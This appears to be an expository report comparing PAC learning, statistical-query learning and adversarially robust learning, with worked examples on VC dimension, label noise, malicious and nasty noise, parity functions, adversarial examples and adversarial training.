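# Formal models of robust learning compared with PAC and statistical-query learning

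## What do PAC learning and adversarial training each set out to do?

Robust learning is a mathematical model of machine learning in which a learner must output a classifier that stays correct when an adversary changes the test input. Interest in it grew after researchers found that image classifiers with high test scores misclassify pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice. The model idealises adversarial training, a common defence against such alterations, without describing any one algorithm.

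This report compares robust learning with two older models. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning concerns what a learner can achieve with random labelled examples. In statistical-query learning, the learner sees no individual examples and can only request averages over the data, which it receives with a small error. All three models address the same basic task.

### Learning to classify

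In supervised classification, a program receives inputs with their correct labels, called training data, and produces a rule, called a classifier, for labelling new inputs. The inputs might be medical scans, labelled 1 if they show a certain abnormality and 0 if they don't. Practitioners hold back some labelled inputs as test data, because errors on the training data are a poor guide to errors on new inputs. A classifier that memorised the training scans and answered 0 for every other scan would make no training errors but would miss every abnormality in new patients' scans.

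A formal model of this task has to specify what information the learner gets, what kind of object it must output, when that output counts as a success, and which resources to measure, usually training examples and computing time.

In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) set out to define a precise model of learning and then find its limits, as computability theory had done for mechanical calculation. His learner draws examples from an arbitrary probability distribution and must finish in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

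Valiant illustrated the kind of guarantee he had in mind with an urn. It holds a huge number of marbles of S types, in unknown proportions, and someone draws marbles at random to learn which types it holds. Rare types may never turn up, so no sample can guarantee a complete list. But Valiant proved that, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough to see types that account for all but a fraction 1/h of the marbles. For ten types and h = 100, that is about 2,900 draws. The bound holds whatever the proportions, because common types show up early and the few rare types that are missed make up only a small fraction of the marbles.

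### The PAC guarantee

PAC learning in its modern form makes the same kind of promise, with two separate numbers where Valiant used the single h. An unknown distribution D produces pairs (x, y) of an input and its label. The error of a classifier f is the probability that it mislabels a random pair:

err(f) = P[f(x) ≠ y], for (x, y) drawn from D.

The learner knows a class H of classifiers, such as all neural networks with a certain architecture. In the simplest version, some member of H labels everything correctly. The class H is PAC learnable if a single learner works for every such D and for all ε and δ between 0 and 1. Given m(ε, δ) independent examples, the learner must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier whose error is at most ε. The sample size m(ε, δ) may depend on ε and δ but not on D.

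Neither allowance can be zero. The confidence parameter δ allows for an unrepresentative sample, such as one in which every scan happens to come from a healthy patient. The accuracy parameter ε allows for details of D that are too rare to show up in a finite sample. The guarantee is called distribution-free because it holds for every D, but it still depends on the strong assumption that the test inputs come from the same D as the training inputs.

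Valiant's definition also limits computing time. Much later work uses the name PAC without this limit and counts only examples. The sample sizes given here also assume no limit on computing time.

In the realizable case, some classifier in H makes no errors. The agnostic case drops this assumption, and the learner's error only has to be within ε of that of the best classifier in H. In an intermediate case, the labels contain no randomness but no classifier in H is perfect. For example, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* that a detailed enough scan may determine the correct diagnosis, even though the rule linking scan to diagnosis is too complicated to belong to H.

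A proper learner must output a member of H, whereas an improper learner may output anything, such as a majority vote among several members. For example, suppose H contains the intervals on a line, each assigning 1 to the points inside it. The majority vote of the intervals from 0 to 1, 2 to 3 and 0 to 3 assigns 1 to two separate stretches, which no single interval does.

The most familiar proper learner is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, which picks the classifier in H with the fewest training errors. Whether it works depends on how rich H is. If H contains every possible function, ERM may well pick the memorising rule.

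### The VC dimension and the number of examples

Theorists measure the richness of a class by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if its members can label that set in every possible way. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

The easiest case is a threshold classifier on a line, which assigns 1 to every number at or above some cut-off a and 0 to the rest. It can give a single point either label, depending on where the cut-off falls. *Growth Functions and VC Dimension* (Sutherland, 2025) shows that it cannot give two points every combination of labels, because no cut-off gives 1 to the left point and 0 to the right one. So d = 1. An interval can contain both of two points, neither, or either one alone, but any interval that contains the outer two of three points also contains the middle one, so d = 2 for intervals.

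*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) proved that, apart from trivial cases and technical conditions, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. An infinite dimension prevents learning because the class then shatters arbitrarily large sets, and a learner that has seen half of such a set can't rule out any labelling of the other half. For example, the class of finite unions of intervals, with no limit on the number of intervals, has infinite VC dimension.

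Blumer and colleagues also gave an example of how a guarantee can hold for every distribution. Suppose a man has a "medium build" if he weighs between 150 and 185 pounds and is between 5'4" and 6'0" tall. On a chart of weight against height, this concept is a rectangle. A learner who doesn't know the limits can take random men, each labelled as medium build or not, and output the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples.

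This rectangle always lies inside the true one, so the only errors are in the margin between the two. If the true rectangle has probability below ε, the error is below ε too. Otherwise, we can mark off a strip along each of its inner sides, just wide enough to have probability ε/4. Once the sample contains a man in each of the four strips, the margin has probability at most ε. The chance that m men all miss a particular strip is at most (1 − ε/4)^m, so the chance that they miss at least one of the four is at most 4(1 − ε/4)^m. That is no more than δ once m reaches (4/ε) ln(4/δ). For an error of 5% and a confidence of 99%, 480 men are enough, however height and weight are distributed in the population.

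For classes in general, Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, settled the realizable case after decades in which the known upper and lower bounds differed by a logarithmic factor. Up to a constant factor, the number of examples that a learner needs, and that the best learner can manage with, is

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε.

Rectangles have d = 4. With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and natural logarithms, the expression comes to about 172. This is not the actual number of examples needed, because the expression omits a constant factor. For these values, the explicit lower bound that Hanneke cites is 88 examples, while the general upper bound of Blumer and colleagues, which covers any learner that outputs a member of H fitting the whole sample, is about 5,100. In the formula, halving the permitted error doubles the number of examples, and for large d, so does doubling the dimension.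 Increasing the confidence has a smaller effect. Cutting δ from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the logarithm only from 4.6 to 13.8, which adds less than 1% to the total for a class of dimension 1,000.

Hanneke's learner is improper. It runs ERM on many overlapping parts of the sample and takes a majority vote. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, cites later work that uses a vote of only three ERM classifiers. The classic guarantee for plain ERM, which is proper, has the same form with an extra factor of log(1/ε) on d, so requiring a proper learner in ordinary PAC learning increases the amount of data needed by at most a logarithmic factor.

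Agnostic learning needs more examples. The number grows as (d + log(1/δ))/ε², and ERM achieves this rate, as Ben-David and colleagues note. The ε is squared because the learner may have to distinguish between two classifiers that both make many mistakes and whose error rates differ by only ε. Similarly, detecting a bias of size ε in a coin takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses.

### Adversarial examples

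All these guarantees are for inputs drawn at random from D, so they don't cover an input that someone has altered to cause a mistake. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) studies such inputs, called adversarial examples. They differ from ordinary inputs by a small, deliberate change that makes a model give a wrong answer with high confidence.

OpenAI's illustration, taken from that paper, shows a panda. After a small calculated change to the image, the image-recognition network GoogLeNet labels it a gibbon with high confidence. The attack takes a single step. The attacker works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's loss, the numerical penalty for a wrong answer that training is meant to reduce. The attacker then moves every value by 0.007 in the direction that increases the loss. This is about the smallest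 difference that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, so a person sees no change.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such a tiny change can have a large effect because its effects on the individual inputs add up. A linear model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and sums the results. If every input value moves by ρ in the worst direction, the sum moves by ρ times n times the average size of a weight. With ρ = 0.007 and an average weight of 0.1, a hundred inputs shift the sum by 0.07, and a hundred thousand inputs shift it by 70. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work, and it did work on a wide variety of models.

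### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs altered during training so as to raise its loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work starts from. First one specifies, for each input x, a perturbation set U(x), which contains the altered inputs that the adversary may substitute for x. For images, a common choice is every picture in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ρ. Training then aims at the following objective, where θ stands for the weights of the network, L for its loss, and E for the average over random pairs (x, y) from D:

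min over θ of E[ max over z in U(x) of L(θ, z, y) ].

Adversarial training aims to find the weights that minimize the average loss when each input has undergone the most damaging change the rules allow.

The procedure alternates between the two parts of this expression. For each training example in a batch, an inner search looks for a harmful z. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point in U(x), take a small step that increases the loss, move the result back into U(x) if it has left, and repeat. An outer update then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered inputs, as ordinary training does on the originals. The search has to start again for each batch because a change that caused errors with the old weights may not cause them with the new ones.

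The weak point is that the inner search may miss the true maximum, in which case the model is trained against a weaker adversary than the one in the formula. To check this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were all similar. This is decent evidence that methods of this type won't find a much higher loss, but they acknowledged that it doesn't rule out a few isolated points where the loss is far higher.

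The search does matter, though. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and attacked it with the one-step method. Adversarial training reduced the share of altered digits that this kind of network misread from 89.4% to 17.9%. Control networks trained on digits with random noise of the same maximum size still misread between 86% and 91%. Random changes mostly cancel out, so a network learns little from them about the few directions that cause errors.

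PAC learning is a standard that any learner can meet or fail, and it comes with theorems about how many examples are enough. Adversarial training is a procedure that aims for low worst-case loss. In practice it lowers this loss on the training examples, but nothing in the procedure itself guarantees that the gain carries over to new ones. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, describe adversarial training as arguably the most successful defence in practice, and treat it in their theory as a robust version of ERM.

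PAC learning and adversarial training also differ in which inputs they count: PAC learning scores a classifier on typical inputs, while adversarial training targets the worst input near each typical one. Networks of the kind that misread 89.4% of the altered digits get only about 1% of ordinary test digits wrong, so they are very good by the PAC measure. That rating is correct, because carefully altered digits almost never occur under D and add almost nothing to the error.

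## How does the statistical-query model differ from PAC learning, and why are both kept?

The PAC guarantees described so far assume that every training label is correct. Some PAC algorithms fail badly when labels are wrong, as some are in practice. One example is the learner described earlier, which outputs the smallest rectangle around all the men labelled as having a medium build. If one label in twenty is wrong, a sample of several hundred men will include some very heavy or very short men labelled "medium build", and the rectangle will stretch to include them. More data makes this worse, because a larger sample tends to include mislabelled men with more extreme builds.

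The simplest formal version of the problem is random classification noise, which Angluin and Laird introduced in 1988. Each label flips with a fixed probability η, independently of everything else, and η must be below 1/2 because at 1/2 the labels carry no information. Theorists found noise-tolerant algorithms for a few classes, one at a time. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, looked for a general condition that would make an algorithm tolerant. He reasoned that an algorithm that uses only averages over large samples should be less sensitive to wrong labels than one that reacts to single examples, so he defined a model in which the learner never sees individual examples.

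### Queries and tolerances

In the statistical-query (SQ) model, the learner gets its information from an oracle, an idealised subroutine whose cost theorists count in calls. It is convenient here to code the two labels as 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. A statistical query has two parts: a function q that assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every possible labelled example, and a tolerance τ. The oracle replies with a number v that satisfies

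|v − E[q(x, y)]| ≤ τ,

where E again stands for the average over random pairs (x, y) from D. The reply may be any number in this range, and the learner has to succeed whichever one it gets.

For example, the learner can estimate the share of men who have a medium build and weigh more than 170 pounds by submitting a function that equals 1 for such men and 0 for all others. If the true share is 0.12 and the tolerance is 0.01, the oracle may return any value from 0.11 to 0.13. The learner cannot request the height, weight and label of one particular man.

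A class is efficiently SQ learnable if the number of queries, the time needed to compute q and the value of 1/τ all grow at most polynomially with 1/ε and the size of the problem. Kearns points out that without these limits, SQ and PAC learning would be equivalent. The oracle's replies always stay within the tolerance, so the definition needs no confidence parameter δ to allow for unrepresentative samples.

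Kearns gave an SQ algorithm for rectangles that avoids the stretching problem. It cuts the weight scale into narrow intervals that each contain the same share of men, which takes only unlabelled data. For each interval, it estimates the fraction of men with a medium build as the ratio of two averages. This fraction is zero below 150 pounds and jumps at the first interval inside the rectangle, so the algorithm places the left side there. It finds the other three sides the same way. A few mislabelled heavy men barely change any of these fractions.

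A learner with ordinary examples can do the oracle's job itself by averaging q over a sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of independent draws strays from its expected value, gives the sample size. To answer T queries within τ, all of them with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to use

2 ln(2T/δ) / τ²

examples for each. With a hundred queries, τ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, that is about 198,000 examples per query and 20 million altogether. Apart from the logarithm, the total is T/τ². Any efficient SQ algorithm therefore gives an efficient PAC algorithm, as Reyzin (2020) notes in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, a survey of the field.

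The simulation draws a new sample for each query because later queries may depend on earlier replies, and therefore on chance features of the samples used to compute them. If the learner picks its queries from a list fixed in advance, one sample can be used for all of them, and its size grows only logarithmically with the length of the list. In the example, the same 198,000 examples would then be enough for all hundred queries.

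### Dividing out the noise

Kearns's main theorem is that every efficient SQ algorithm can also run on data with random label noise, at any rate below 1/2. The proof needs only a little algebra. Because y is either 1 or −1, any query function splits into two parts:

q(x, y) = a(x) + b(x)·y,

where a(x) = [q(x, 1) + q(x, −1)]/2 and b(x) = [q(x, 1) − q(x, −1)]/2. The average of a(x) doesn't involve the labels, so label noise has no effect on it. The average of b(x)·y is the correlation between b and the label.

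Let y′ be the noisy label. It equals y with probability 1 − η and −y with probability η, so for a given input its average is (1 − η)y − ηy = (1 − 2η)y. Hence

E[b(x)·y′] = (1 − 2η) · E[b(x)·y].

The noise shrinks the label's correlation with every function by the same factor, 1 − 2η. The learner can therefore estimate the query's average on clean data by measuring the correlation on noisy data, dividing it by 1 − 2η and adding the average of a(x).

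The division also magnifies the sampling error. For its final estimate to be accurate to within τ, the learner has to measure the noisy correlation to within about (1 − 2η)τ, which multiplies the number of examples it needs by 1/(1 − 2η)². This factor is about 1.6 when 10% of the labels are wrong, 25 at 40% and 2,500 at 49%.

If η is unknown, the learner can run the SQ algorithm for each of several closely spaced guesses at η and keep the classifier that disagrees least with a large noisy sample. A classifier with true error e disagrees with the noisy labels at the rate η + (1 − 2η)e, so the one with the lowest true error also has the lowest disagreement.

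This theorem replaced a case-by-case search for noise-tolerant algorithms with a general method. Kearns found SQ versions of almost all the efficient PAC algorithms then known, which made them noise-tolerant. But an SQ version can need a larger sample. For conjunctions (rules such as "x₃ and x₇ and x₁₂") involving only k of the available variables, the best noise-free algorithm that Kearns discusses needs a sample proportional to k, while his SQ version needs one proportional to k³. Jackson (2001) proved in *On the Efficiency of Noise-Tolerant PAC Algorithms Derived from Statistical Queries* that algorithms obtained this way are not always the most efficient possible.

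The derivation also requires that the noise not depend on the input. Kearns showed that the noise rate may vary over time, even in bursts, as long as this condition holds. If doctors mislabel mostly the faint scans, however, the shrinking factor differs from one input to another, and dividing by a single number no longer corrects for it.

### Parity functions

Many PAC algorithms have SQ versions, but Kearns used parity functions to prove that the two models are not equivalent. Each input is a string of n bits, and a parity function looks only at a secret subset of the positions. Its label is 1 if the number of ones in those positions is even and −1 if it is odd. The learner has to find the right subset among 2^n possibilities.

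With clean examples this is easy. Each example gives one linear equation, modulo 2, in the n unknown bits that mark which positions belong to the subset. Solving these equations by Gaussian elimination finds the subset. For n = 50, about 60 random examples are enough. A given wrong subset fits each example with probability 1/2, so it fits all 60 with probability 2^−60. There are fewer than 2^50 wrong subsets, so the chance that any of them fits all the data is below 2^−10, or about one in a thousand.

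An SQ learner can't do anything like this, even if it knows that every input string is equally likely. Two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their correlation is zero. Geometrically, they are like perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the label-dependent part b(x) of a query is like a vector of length at most 1. By a generalisation of Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of the correlations between b and all the parity functions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parity functions can have a correlation with b larger than τ in absolute value.

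For all the other parity functions, the average of a(x) alone is within τ of the true answer. If the oracle always returns this average, each query rules out at most 1/τ² of the 2^n parity functions. The learner has to rule out all but one, because any two parity functions differ on half of the inputs, so every classifier has an error of at least 1/4 on at least one of the two. The learner therefore needs at least (2^n − 1)τ² queries.

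With n = 50 and τ = 0.001, there are about 1.1 × 10^15 parity functions, and each query rules out at most a million. An SQ learner therefore needs about 1.1 billion queries, while elimination solves the same problem from 60 examples. With n = 100, the SQ learner needs about 10^24 queries and elimination needs about 110 examples.

A smaller tolerance τ doesn't reduce the total number of examples needed by a learner that estimates its averages from examples. Each reply takes about 1/τ² examples, and the learner needs about 2^n·τ² replies, so the total is about 2^n examples whatever the tolerance. Reyzin's survey includes a theorem of this kind, by Yang, for an oracle that returns the actual averages of random samples.

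The same method works for other classes. The statistical query dimension of a class is the largest number d for which it contains d functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/d in absolute value. Blum and others proved in 1994 that an SQ learner with tolerance τ needs at least (dτ² − 1)/2 queries to do noticeably better than guessing. Parity functions on n bits have VC dimension n but statistical query dimension 2^n. Decision trees are also hard for SQ learners, because even a small tree can compute the parity of a few bits, and there are many ways to choose those bits.

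### What an SQ lower bound proves

An SQ lower bound rules out every algorithm that can work with approximate averages, and it needs no unproved assumption about computation. But it doesn't apply to algorithms that use examples in other ways, such as Gaussian elimination, which can be very fast.

Elimination depends on exact relations between particular examples. If a new input is the sum, modulo 2, of some earlier ones, then their labels determine its label. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003), in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, calculated how quickly noise destroys this. A label deduced from s noisy examples is correct with probability

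1/2 + (1 − 2η)^s / 2.

With 50 bits, a typical new input is the sum of about 25 of the examples that elimination keeps. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the deduced label is correct only 50.2% of the time.

Blum and colleagues found an algorithm that learns parity functions from noisy labels in time 2^O(n/log n) instead of roughly 2^n. It collects far more examples than are needed to identify the secret subset of bits that determines the label, then adds together pairs that agree on a block of bits, so that the block becomes zero. Repeating this for other blocks produces very simple inputs, each the sum of few enough examples that its label still contains a usable signal. The gain in speed is small, but it shows that an algorithm can tolerate noise without having an efficient SQ version. If the secret subset lies within the first log n · log log n bits (up to a constant factor), the algorithm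 runs in polynomial time at any fixed noise rate below 1/2, although no efficient SQ algorithm exists. For parity functions on all n bits, researchers still conjecture that learning from noisy labels is hard enough to base cryptography on.

The other well-known exception is the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm, which looks for short vectors among the whole-number combinations of a given set of vectors. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) uses it to efficiently solve a problem that earlier work had shown to be hard for SQ and gradient-based algorithms. *SQ Lower Bounds for Random Sparse Planted Vector Problem* (2023) proves an SQ lower bound for recovering a hidden vector with few nonzero entries, and an existing LLL method beats that bound.

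*Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) points out that LLL and Gaussian elimination both exploit very precise algebraic structure and fail under even a small amount of noise. An SQ lower bound is therefore fairly strong evidence that a problem with noisy data is hard, but much weaker evidence when the data satisfy exact equations. The same caution applies to the SQ lower bound for robust learning.

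### When an adversary corrupts the training data

Random label noise is mild because it affects all inputs alike. In 1985 Valiant proposed a much harsher kind, now called malicious noise. With probability η, independently for each example, an adversary may replace the example with any input and any label. The adversary knows the true classifier, the distribution D and the internal state of the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computing power.

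A learner can't divide this noise out, because the adversary decides which averages to distort and in which direction. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that for almost any class a learner can guarantee an error below ε only if

η < ε / (1 + ε).

A simplified version of their proof uses two classifiers, f and g, which agree on an input v and disagree on an input u. Let u have probability ε and v have probability 1 − ε. If f is correct, the adversary uses every opportunity to insert u with the label that g gives it. The learner then sees u with f's label with probability (1 − η)ε and with g's label with probability η. These probabilities are equal when η = ε/(1 + ε). At that value, the data have the same distribution if g is correct and the adversary inserts u with f's label. The learner therefore cannot tell the two cases apart, however much data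 it sees, so whichever label it chooses for u, its error is ε in one of them.

For an error of 10%, the limit on malicious noise is about 9.1%. With random label noise, an SQ algorithm could reach the same error even if 40% of the labels were wrong.

SQ algorithms still have some protection against malicious noise. Corrupting a fraction η of the data moves the average of a function with values between −1 and 1 by at most 2η, so a query with a tolerance comfortably above 2η still gets a valid reply. Reyzin cites a stronger result by Aslam and Decatur that any efficiently SQ-learnable class is efficiently learnable with malicious noise at a rate proportional to ε, up to logarithmic factors. Kearns and Li's bound implies that no algorithm can tolerate a much higher rate.

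Nasty noise, which Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced in 2002, gives the adversary even more power. The adversary sees the whole clean sample before choosing which examples to corrupt, up to a fraction of about η. It can therefore delete informative examples, such as the only scans that show a rare disease. The lowest error a learner can guarantee is η/(1 − η) with malicious noise (Kearns and Li's bound, rearranged) and 2η with nasty noise. At a noise rate of 5%, these are 5.3% and 10%.

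These figures ignore computing time, and until recently no one had worked out whether nasty noise is harder for efficient algorithms in particular. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, proved that for distribution-free learning the two kinds are essentially equivalent. If an efficient algorithm reaches error ε with malicious noise at rate η, then another efficient algorithm reaches an error of about

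ε(1 − η) + η

with nasty noise at the same rate. For η = 5% and the best malicious-noise error of 5.3%, this gives the same 10% as before. The main idea of the proof is that deleting examples has the same effect as changing the distribution D. A distribution-free learner has to work for the changed distribution too, and the extra η in the formula covers the difference between the two distributions. A further step shows that the adversary gains almost nothing from seeing the sample before choosing what to corrupt.

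The equivalence fails when the learner only has to work for one fixed distribution. Assuming one-way functions exist, the most basic assumption in cryptography, Blanc and colleagues constructed classes for which the tolerable rates of malicious and nasty noise differ by an arbitrarily large factor. In these classes, part of the data encodes a key that the learner needs to predict the rest. An adversary limited to malicious noise can only add examples that contradict the true ones, so the learner notices the contradiction and treats that bit of the key as missing. With nasty noise, the adversary can overwrite a bit of the key without being detected.

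Even for a fixed distribution, the gap shrinks to a factor of at most two for algorithms that ignore contradictory examples. These include SQ algorithms that use only correlations of the form E[b(x)·y], because the examples (x, 1) and (x, −1) add b(x) and −b(x) to the total, which cancel.

The error limits for malicious and nasty noise also depend on the classifier always giving the same answer to the same input. In the proof with f and g, a classifier that labels u by tossing a coin has an error of only ε/2 in both cases. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, showed that randomised classifiers can, in general, halve the best possible error for malicious noise. For nasty noise, they can reduce it from 2η to 3η/2, or to η if the learner knows the distribution of the inputs. Blanc's algorithms need a sample that grows only linearly with the VC dimension. When no single input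 has a substantial probability, deterministic classifiers can match these errors.

In Blanc's title, "robust learning" means learning from corrupted training data. Under malicious or nasty noise, the adversary acts before or during training, and the test inputs are ordinary draws from D. Security researchers study the practical counterpart as data poisoning. This report uses "robust learning" for the problem that adversarial training addresses, in which the training examples are clean and the adversary alters the test inputs. Montasser likewise treats corruption at training time as a separate, complementary line of work. A guarantee against one kind of adversary doesn't provide a guarantee against the other. The networks that misread altered digits had learned from uncorrupted data, so tolerance to corrupted training data would not have prevented their errors.

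### Which model describes gradient descent?

Neural networks learn by gradient descent in both ordinary and adversarial training. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient of the loss on each example in a batch, averages these gradients and rounds the result to the precision of the computer's arithmetic. This approximate average closely resembles the reply to a statistical query, which suggests that gradient descent can do no more than an SQ algorithm and so could never learn parity functions efficiently.

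*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) showed that whether gradient descent can do more than an SQ algorithm depends on batch size and precision. Let b be the number of examples in a batch, n the number of input bits, and ρ the precision, meaning that the computer rounds each component of the gradient to a multiple of ρ. In the paper's main setting, every step uses a new batch. Gradient descent can always simulate any SQ algorithm. If b is below 1/(8ρ), it can also simulate any PAC algorithm. If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², it can do no more than an SQ algorithm.

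When ρ = 2^−10, or about 0.001, 1/(8ρ) is 128, so gradient descent has the full power of PAC learning with batches of up to 127 examples. With n = 1,000, log(n)/ρ² is about 7 million, and only batches well above that size reduce gradient descent to SQ learning. The theorems don't cover batch sizes in between, such as 1,000. Three more bits of precision would extend the PAC result to b = 1,000, which requires ρ to be below 1/8,000.

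Small batches are so powerful because the effect of a single example survives rounding. Suppose a query function takes only the values 0 and 1. In a batch of 100, each example with value 1 adds 0.01 to the average, about ten times the precision, so the exact count can be recovered from the rounded average. Abbe and colleagues use such counts to extract whole examples. They count how many examples in a batch begin with a given string of bits, and lengthen the string, with a new batch each time, until only one example matches. They then read off that example's remaining bits. Once the network can recover single examples, it can run any PAC algorithm on them, including Gaussian elimination.

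In a batch of a billion, by contrast, one example changes the average by a billionth. The average over the batch typically differs from the average over D by about 0.00003, far less than the rounding error. An SQ oracle with a tolerance somewhat below ρ could have supplied the same gradient.

Practical training goes through the same data many times instead of drawing new examples for every step. Abbe and colleagues also analysed the extreme case in which every step uses all m training examples. Gradient descent can then simulate any PAC algorithm that uses m examples, if ρ is below 1/(8m). At ρ = 2^−10 this covers algorithms that use up to 127 examples, including elimination with 60 examples on 50 bits. An SQ learner with a tolerance of 0.001 would need a billion queries for the same task.

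The limit in the other direction is looser than for new batches. Their proof that full-batch training is no stronger than SQ learning requires m to exceed roughly the number of steps times the number of weights, divided by ρ². They left open whether, at a fixed precision, a larger network or longer training could simulate any PAC algorithm. They expected similar results for small batches drawn repeatedly from a fixed training set, which they called perhaps the most realistic case, but gave no details.

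These theorems show what gradient descent can do on a network built for the purpose. Abbe and colleagues stress that their networks need very specific starting weights and look nothing like those in use, so the results don't explain why deep learning works. The results do show that whether an SQ lower bound applies to gradient descent depends on the batch size and the precision.

### Why both models survive

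PAC learning is kept alongside the SQ model because it gives theorists their best account of how much data a task requires. Parity functions on 50 bits have a VC dimension of 50, so a modest sample is enough to learn them, but the SQ model needs an enormous number of queries. The SQ model also classes some tasks as infeasible even though fast algorithms exist for them.

To prove that a class has no efficient PAC algorithm, theorists generally have to assume that some cryptographic problem is hard. They can prove SQ lower bounds without such an assumption, often with a short counting argument like the one for parity. Showing that an algorithm needs only averages is also enough to prove that it tolerates random label noise.

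The SQ model also proved useful beyond handling noise. *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Clique* (2012) mentions applications to differential privacy and to learning on many processors at once. Differential privacy protects the people in a data set by adding random errors to whatever an algorithm computes from their records. An SQ algorithm can handle these errors because it already tolerates errors up to τ. It is also easy to spread over many machines, since each can average its own share of the data.

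More recently, researchers have shown that any efficient SQ algorithm can be turned into an efficient replicable one. A replicable algorithm, run on two independent samples with the same internal random choices, outputs exactly the same classifier both times with high probability. For years, the known efficient replicable PAC algorithms covered only SQ-learnable classes or restricted kinds of data distribution. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (Noivirt, Sorrell and Tsfadia, 2026) then gave an efficient replicable algorithm that learns parity functions from clean labels under any distribution. Efficient private algorithms for parity functions already existed. So privacy and replicability, like noise tolerance, are sometimes possible without an SQ algorithm, but each such case has needed its own method.

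## How is robust learning defined, and which assumptions does it share with the other two models?

PAC and SQ learning both score a classifier on unaltered inputs drawn from D. Robust learning uses random training examples, as PAC learning does, but scores more strictly: a classifier counts as correct on an input only if it correctly classifies every altered version that an adversary could submit. Most later theory, including the 2026 work of Hanneke and Shaeiri, uses the definition set out by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*.

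### The standard definition

The perturbation map U assigns to each input x its perturbation set U(x), and the learner knows U. Besides the small pixel changes described earlier, U(x) could contain, for instance, all small rotations of an image x. The theory works for any map that never assigns an empty set.

The robust error of a classifier f is the probability that a random test input has at least one allowed perturbation that f gets wrong:

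R(f) = P[f(z) ≠ y for at least one z in U(x)], for (x, y) drawn from D.

Here y is the label of the original input x. An alternative definition uses the true label of z instead.

The adversary in this formula knows f and has unlimited computing time. If even one of the billions of pictures in U(x) fools the classifier, x counts as a full error, even if no real attacker could find that picture. Mądry and colleagues suggested a practical target, robustness to a weaker adversary that uses only the gradients of the loss. They compared this limit to cryptography, where a standard attack model allows the adversary only polynomial computing time.

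A class H is robustly PAC learnable with respect to U if a single learner works for every distribution D and all ε and δ between 0 and 1. Given m independent, unaltered examples, the learner must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier f that satisfies

R(f) ≤ R*(H) + ε,

where R*(H) is the lowest robust error that classifiers in H can reach (or come arbitrarily close to). The sample size m may depend on ε, δ, H and U, but not on D. In the realizable case, some member of H has a robust error of zero, so the learner's robust error must be at most ε.

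Realizability is a stronger assumption in robust learning than in PAC learning. Some classifier in H must label every input correctly, as in PAC learning, and must also give the same label throughout that input's perturbation set. No classifier can do this if a scan labelled 0 and a scan labelled 1 can both turn into the same altered scan, unless such pairs have probability zero.

If U(x) = {x}, the adversary cannot change any input, so robust error equals ordinary error. PAC learning is therefore a special case of robust learning, and any lower bound on the number of examples needed for PAC learning also applies to a robust learner that must handle every possible map U.

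Most authors intend U(x) to contain x itself, so that robust error is never below ordinary error, but the definition doesn't require this. If U(x) contained only a 10% brighter version of the scan, robust error would be the ordinary error on the brightened scans.

### An example with thresholds

Suppose the inputs are numbers, spread uniformly over two intervals, from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 1. The true label is 1 for numbers at or above 0.5 and 0 for the rest. The adversary may move any number by up to 0.1 in either direction.

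A threshold classifier with its cut-off at 0.45 has an ordinary error of zero, because no input falls between 0.4 and 0.6. But the adversary can push any input between 0.35 and 0.4 to 0.45 or beyond, where the classifier outputs 1 instead of 0. The adversary can't cause errors on inputs with label 1, because it can't move them below 0.5. The vulnerable inputs therefore cover a length of 0.05 out of 0.8, so the robust error is 0.05/0.8 = 6.25%.

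For any cut-off a between 0.4 and 0.6, the same calculation gives a robust error of |a − 0.5|/0.8. All these cut-offs have zero PAC error, but only 0.5 has zero robust error. The others have robust errors of up to 12.5%.

Random changes would cause far fewer errors than an adversary's changes. If each input moved by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1, the classifier with its cut-off at 0.45 would be wrong only 0.78% of the time. For example, an input at 0.36 has to move at least 0.09 to the right to cause an error, which happens with probability 5% under random changes but every time with an adversary.

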